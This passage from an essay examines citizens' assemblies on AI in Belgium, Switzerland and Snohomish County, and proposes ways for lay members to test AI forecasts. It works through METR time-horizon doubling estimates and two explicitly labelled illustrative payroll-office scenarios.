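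Neither report describes a comparison group that heard different speakers or none. The Belgian questions covered general attitudes, such as trust in AI, which don't show whether members had become better at judging its risks. Organisers could have asked members how many of every 100 Belgian jobs AI would replace by 2030, then compared their answers with experts' estimates and eventually with the actual number.

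The survey before the Swiss assembly covered advanced AI only in general terms. Of the 734 respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were concerned about job losses. Yet the assembly made work one of its five main issues, and none of its final proposals deals directly with losing control of AI. The closest it came was a general call, in the preamble to its report, to limit AI's ability to make decisions autonomously.

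The difference might have come from the speakers, from how members merged and ranked the issues, or from the 40 members having different concerns from the wider group. The members may also have found loss of control harder to imagine than retraining, a problem a short briefing can ease.

### What the authorities did next

Snohomish County's council made the firmest commitment, passing a resolution that supported the assembly and agreeing to receive its recommendations. In July 2026 it recognised the members' work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Jared Mead, one of the councillors behind the resolution, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that filing the recommendations away would be disappointing.

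New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an announcement for a November 2026 event with Mead among the speakers, describes what the assembly did but doesn't mention the council adopting any recommendations. This omission is only weak evidence that the council hasn't acted. Assembly members would be in a stronger position if the council had promised to accept or reject each recommendation by a certain date and give its reasons. They proposed a standing oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees that would classify AI systems by risk and plan their audits. If the council creates the board, residents could keep questioning the county's systems after the assembly disbands.

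In Belgium, a government minister answered members' questions on the second weekend, and the organisers planned a ceremony in May 2024 at which the government, European institutions, companies and civil society would respond. The members wrote that they had done their part and now expected decision-makers to do theirs. The Swiss organisers promised to publicise the proposals and explore how to use them in future debates. This does not require any public authority to respond. In Britain, Connected by Data (2024) asked the organisers of future summits to include a similar public panel.

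### Could they not do it, or did nobody ask?

The lack of technical challenges may mean that lay people cannot find faults in a forecast, or that the organisers never gave them the chance.

The second explanation fits these assemblies better. The Belgian organisers deliberately excluded the technical side, the Swiss organisers asked for issues and proposals, and the Snohomish assembly asked how a county should use AI. Participants couldn't dispute the growth rate in a forecast they hadn't seen, so these assemblies aren't evidence that they would have failed if they had seen one.

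Some evidence does suggest that members lacked the ability, or at least the confidence, to challenge estimates. The Belgian members apparently did not challenge the 7% estimate they were given. They also wrote that they had not fully developed a view on the economy, and asked for a separate panel on it. But they recognised that they knew too little, which is a good sign, and more time with an economist might have solved much of the problem.

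A group chosen by lot may also include someone with technical knowledge. If 3% of adults worked in software, a random group of 40 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). Snohomish's assembly had a software engineer, Dhruv Raithatha, who used AI every day. He joined hoping to help the county become more efficient, and said the discussions made him think more about social effects. Someone like him could help the others understand a model, though they might defer to him too easily.

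A third explanation is that voting rules favour broad principles. In Snohomish, a recommendation needed at least 80% support, so if all 29 members voted, any six could block it. A recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department, got 79%, which would be 23 votes, one short. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution, which hardly anyone could oppose.

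Even a correct objection to a model's assumptions would probably do badly under such a rule, because most members might not feel able to judge it. Snohomish reduced the problem by including proposals with between 50% and 80% support in its report, but an objection that only three people understood would still be left out. Organisers could send technical objections to the modellers for a written answer and put only recommendations to a vote.

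### A chance to find out in Ireland

In June 2026, the Irish parliament's committee on AI called for a national citizens' assembly on the subject. The committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, cited an IMF estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs, and said it is not yet clear whether the overall effect will be good or bad (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In Scotland, a report to the government recommends making such an assembly permanent, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

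If Ireland goes ahead, its organisers could split the assembly in half at random and give both halves that estimate. One half would discuss AI and work. The other would also see how economists produced the 40%, what they meant by "affect" and which assumptions mattered most, then have an afternoon to find the weakest assumption. The economists would have to reply in writing. If the second half raised objections that changed the estimate and the first half raised none, the brief was probably the main obstacle. If neither half found a weakness, there would be more reason to doubt that lay people can challenge such estimates.

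## A worked example: from a forecast to two scenarios a reader can challenge

An assembly testing a forecast would need one that its members could examine and challenge in an afternoon. The example below is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with real measurements of AI and ends with two scenarios set in the payroll office of an invented bus company.

### From 27 hours to a date

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best public AIs had time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. To get a date from this, a forecaster also has to decide what time horizon the milestone requires. This example uses one working year (2,000 hours) and three working years (6,000 hours), the two values Kokotajlo has used for an automated coder.

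Anyone can estimate the answer by doubling 27 until it passes the target: 54, 108, 216, 432, 864, 1,728, 3,456. Six doublings fall a little short of 2,000 hours and seven overshoot it, so the wait is between 22 and 25 months. A formula gives the exact figure:

months to milestone = doubling time × log2(required time horizon ÷ current time horizon)

The log2 term is the number of doublings needed, which is about 6.2 for one working year. Multiplying that by the doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 22 months. The table also shows results for a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo and colleagues used until April 2026. The table counts whole months from November 2026.

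| Doubling time | One working year needed | Three working years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 22 months (September 2028) | 28 months (March 2029) |
| 5.5 months | 34 months (September 2029) | 43 months (June 2030) |

Tripling the requirement adds only about six months at the faster pace, because it takes 1.6 more doublings. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 5.5 months adds twelve months. A reader with time to challenge only one assumption should therefore question the doubling time rather than the requirement.

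The inputs also don't quite match. The 27-hour figure is the top of a range for a 50% success rate, whereas Kokotajlo stated his requirement at 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers fit a curve showing how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then find the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. The 80% horizon is always shorter, so all four dates are too early for his requirement.

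Steady doubling is a structural assumption. METR tried several curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or one kind of accelerating curve. But a curve that fits up to 27 hours, the longest horizon in the November results, may not continue to 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long. Lifland and colleagues aren't sure that any finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder. If none would be, the formula has no answer.

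Other curves give different dates. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, as in the accelerating version of the original *AI 2027* model, the 22 months would become 17. *METR Time Horizons* instead predicts that growth will fall back from about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months) towards threefold in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If that happened after one more fast year, the 22 months would become 34. METR's November figure shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

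*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some support to using a single doubling time from here on. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, multiplying task length by the same factor increased difficulty by about the same amount. The data don't cover projects that take a year, though.

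Even forecasts for the same year are hard to judge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she thought her prediction was much too cautious. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, but it comes from a new set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

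### Two versions of one payroll office

To turn METR's time-horizon chart into a scenario about a payroll office, a writer has to add assumptions and invent the remaining details. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR itself warns against reading even an eight-hour horizon that way. Its tasks are mostly software work, they have clear goals that a computer can score, and the human completion times come from people who were new to the project.

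Each sentence in the two stories below is labeled as an output, an assumption or an invention. An output comes from the formula and changes if someone changes a number. An assumption is not in the formula but must be true for the formula to apply to the office. An invention is a detail the writer could replace without affecting the outputs or assumptions.

The fastest result, 22 months, leads to this story:

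> In September 2028, the best AIs can complete half of all test software projects that would take a skilled person a year. *(Output)* That is enough for software firms to hand over whole programs. *(Assumption)* The AIs do as well on real business software as on the tests. *(Assumption)* A bus company's payroll supplier has an AI rewrite its program in a week. *(Invention)* The company cuts its payroll office from eight clerks to two. *(Invention)* Maria, who checked overtime for split shifts by hand, is one of those who leave. *(Invention)* The new program gets that overtime wrong, and 60 drivers each lose $200 a month. *(Invention)* They complain, but nobody left in the office knows the rule, so it takes three months to fix. *(Invention)*

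The slowest result, 43 months, leads to this one:

> In June 2030, the best AIs can complete half of all test software projects that would take a skilled person three years. *(Output)* One-year projects were not enough for software firms to hand over whole programs. *(Assumption)* The AIs do as well on real business software as on the tests. *(Assumption)* The bus company's payroll clerks have been correcting AI-written updates since 2027. *(Invention)* When an AI rewrites the whole program, the company runs the old and new versions together for two months. *(Invention)* The new one gets overtime for split shifts wrong, but Maria notices before anyone loses money. *(Invention)* The company does not replace clerks who leave, and by 2032 the office has shrunk from eight to two. *(Invention)* Maria is one of the two. *(Invention)*

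The drivers lose $36,000 in the fast story and nothing in the slow one, but none of that difference comes from the formula. Although a later date gives the company more time to prepare, it doesn't make the company run two programs side by side, and a careful company could do that in 2028.

The labels are also imprecise, because the output sentences contain inputs. The month is a result, but the writer chose "a year" and "three years". Both stories depend on the unstated assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Labels only mark sentences that are already there, so a writer would also need something like assumption-based planning to find this assumption.

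### Objections that change the harm

Suppose a payroll clerk at another company reads the fast story. She objects that nobody wrote down the split-shift rule, so an AI couldn't learn it. She is disputing the assumption that AIs do as well on real business software as on tests.

Some evidence supports her. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and says that most real work draws on background knowledge that people in the job already have. Trying again may not help either. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The split-shift rule could easily be one it always fails. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading AIs met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from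 its office. But that office does research, and payroll may be easier.

Her objection doesn't change the September 2028 date, because the AIs would still pass the same tests, but it does change the size of the mistake. If she can name five unwritten rules like this one, each affecting a different 60 drivers, 300 drivers lose a total of $180,000 over the three months. She might add that any sensible supplier would notice the problem and wait. That would delay the rewrite, but we can't use the formula to work out by how long.

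A union official would probably start with the job cuts. The company decides whether to go from eight clerks to two, whatever the time horizon is. If the union had an agreement that no jobs are cut until the new program has matched the old one for two months, Maria would still be there to catch the mistake, and the drivers might lose nothing. The official has replaced an invented sentence with a more hopeful one, which again leaves the date unchanged.

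The official could also ask whose losses the $36,000 includes, since it covers only the drivers. If the six clerks each earned $3,000 a month and took four months to find new work, together they would lose $72,000, twice as much as the drivers. In the slow story nobody is dismissed, but six jobs still disappear, and the total doesn't include the people who would have applied for them. An analyst might reasonably leave them out because they are hard to count, but should say so.

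### Objections that change the date

An engineer would be more likely to challenge the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examines an analysis in which METR treated the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times came from only a few attempts and others were estimates. If the times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

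That moves the fast date by only about four months and the slow one by about seven. Other corrections matter even less. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the fast date forward by two months at most. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, which would move the fast date by about two months. The gap between 3.6 and 5.5 months is much larger, so it depends more on which period's growth will continue than on errors in timing people.

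ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are. Recent AIs would then be further ahead than the chart shows, and the true doubling time could be shorter.

The uncertainty about a single AI can also be lopsided. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. If the 27-hour figure had the same proportional spread, the fast date could be nine months earlier or four months later. The new tasks may have narrowed that range.

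The engineer's best objection is the mismatch in success rates. Suppose an AI's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. The starting point then falls from 27 hours to 5.4, so reaching the requirement takes 2.3 more doublings. The fast date moves to June 2029 and the slow one to July 2031. METR publishes horizons at both rates, so a writer could replace this guess with a measurement. If the writer used the 80% horizon, the output sentence would have to describe AIs that complete 80% of year-long projects, not half.

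A sceptic would say that the 27-hour figure describes performance on tests, not at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one category, so the 46% average hides large differences between types of task.

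If the sceptic starts from three hours instead of 27, the fast result rises from 22 to 34 months and the slow one from 43 to 60. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further, using an 80% success rate. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. Getting from 12 minutes to a working year would take about 48 months even if the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and Naam argues that it is growing much more slowly.

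Naam discusses one reply, that some of the tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a good deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to complete about 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

More fundamentally, a sceptic who changes the measure has to apply it to the requirement as well as to the starting point. Suppose AIs' horizons are always nine times shorter on real work than on tests. The AI in the fast story, which can handle a one-year test project, can then handle about six weeks of real work, but it still arrives in September 2028. The sceptic has shown that the AI is weaker than described, but the date changes only if the supplier needs an AI that can do a full year of real work. People who maintain payroll software would be better judges of whether the supplier needs that than AI forecasters would.

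The sceptic can also ask whether a 3.6-month doubling time applies outside software tests. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that it may not have sped up as much in other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Payroll falls in between, because a computer can check a payslip against a written rule but not against one that only Maria knows.

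### What the writer would have to disclose

To make their objections, these people needed the labels, the numbers behind them and some idea of what the writer had left out, as well as the stories. The table lists what a published scenario would need, with rough word counts for this example.

| What to disclose | Cost in length | Cost in readability |
|---|---|---|
| Every number in the formula, with its source, date and success rate | 50 words | Low, if it goes below the story |
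| The shape of the curve, and the date under at least one other shape | 30 words | The story loses its single memorable date |
| A label on every sentence | 16 words | High, because it interrupts the story throughout |
| Assumptions the story doesn't mention, such as no deliberate slowdown | 40 words | Moderate, since a long list can look like an excuse |
| Whose losses the harm figure includes and leaves out | 30 words | Low, though it makes a human story drier |
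| What evidence is secret, and whether the result depends on it | 30 words | Low, but it may make readers suspicious |
| Who will answer objections, and by when | 20 words | Almost none, but answering takes staff time |

This adds up to a little over 200 words, nearly as many as the two stories together. Most of the notes would not grow much with a longer story, but the labels would.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good model for telling readers about evidence they can't see. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know roughly what is missing and that the conclusions depend on it.

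The labels are the hardest item to justify to an editor. A publisher could print the story without labels first and a labelled copy after it, though many people would read only the first. For a scenario as long as *AI 2027*, the writers might label only the sentences that the ending depends on. They would then be choosing which of their own assumptions readers notice, so they should let readers request a label for any other sentence.
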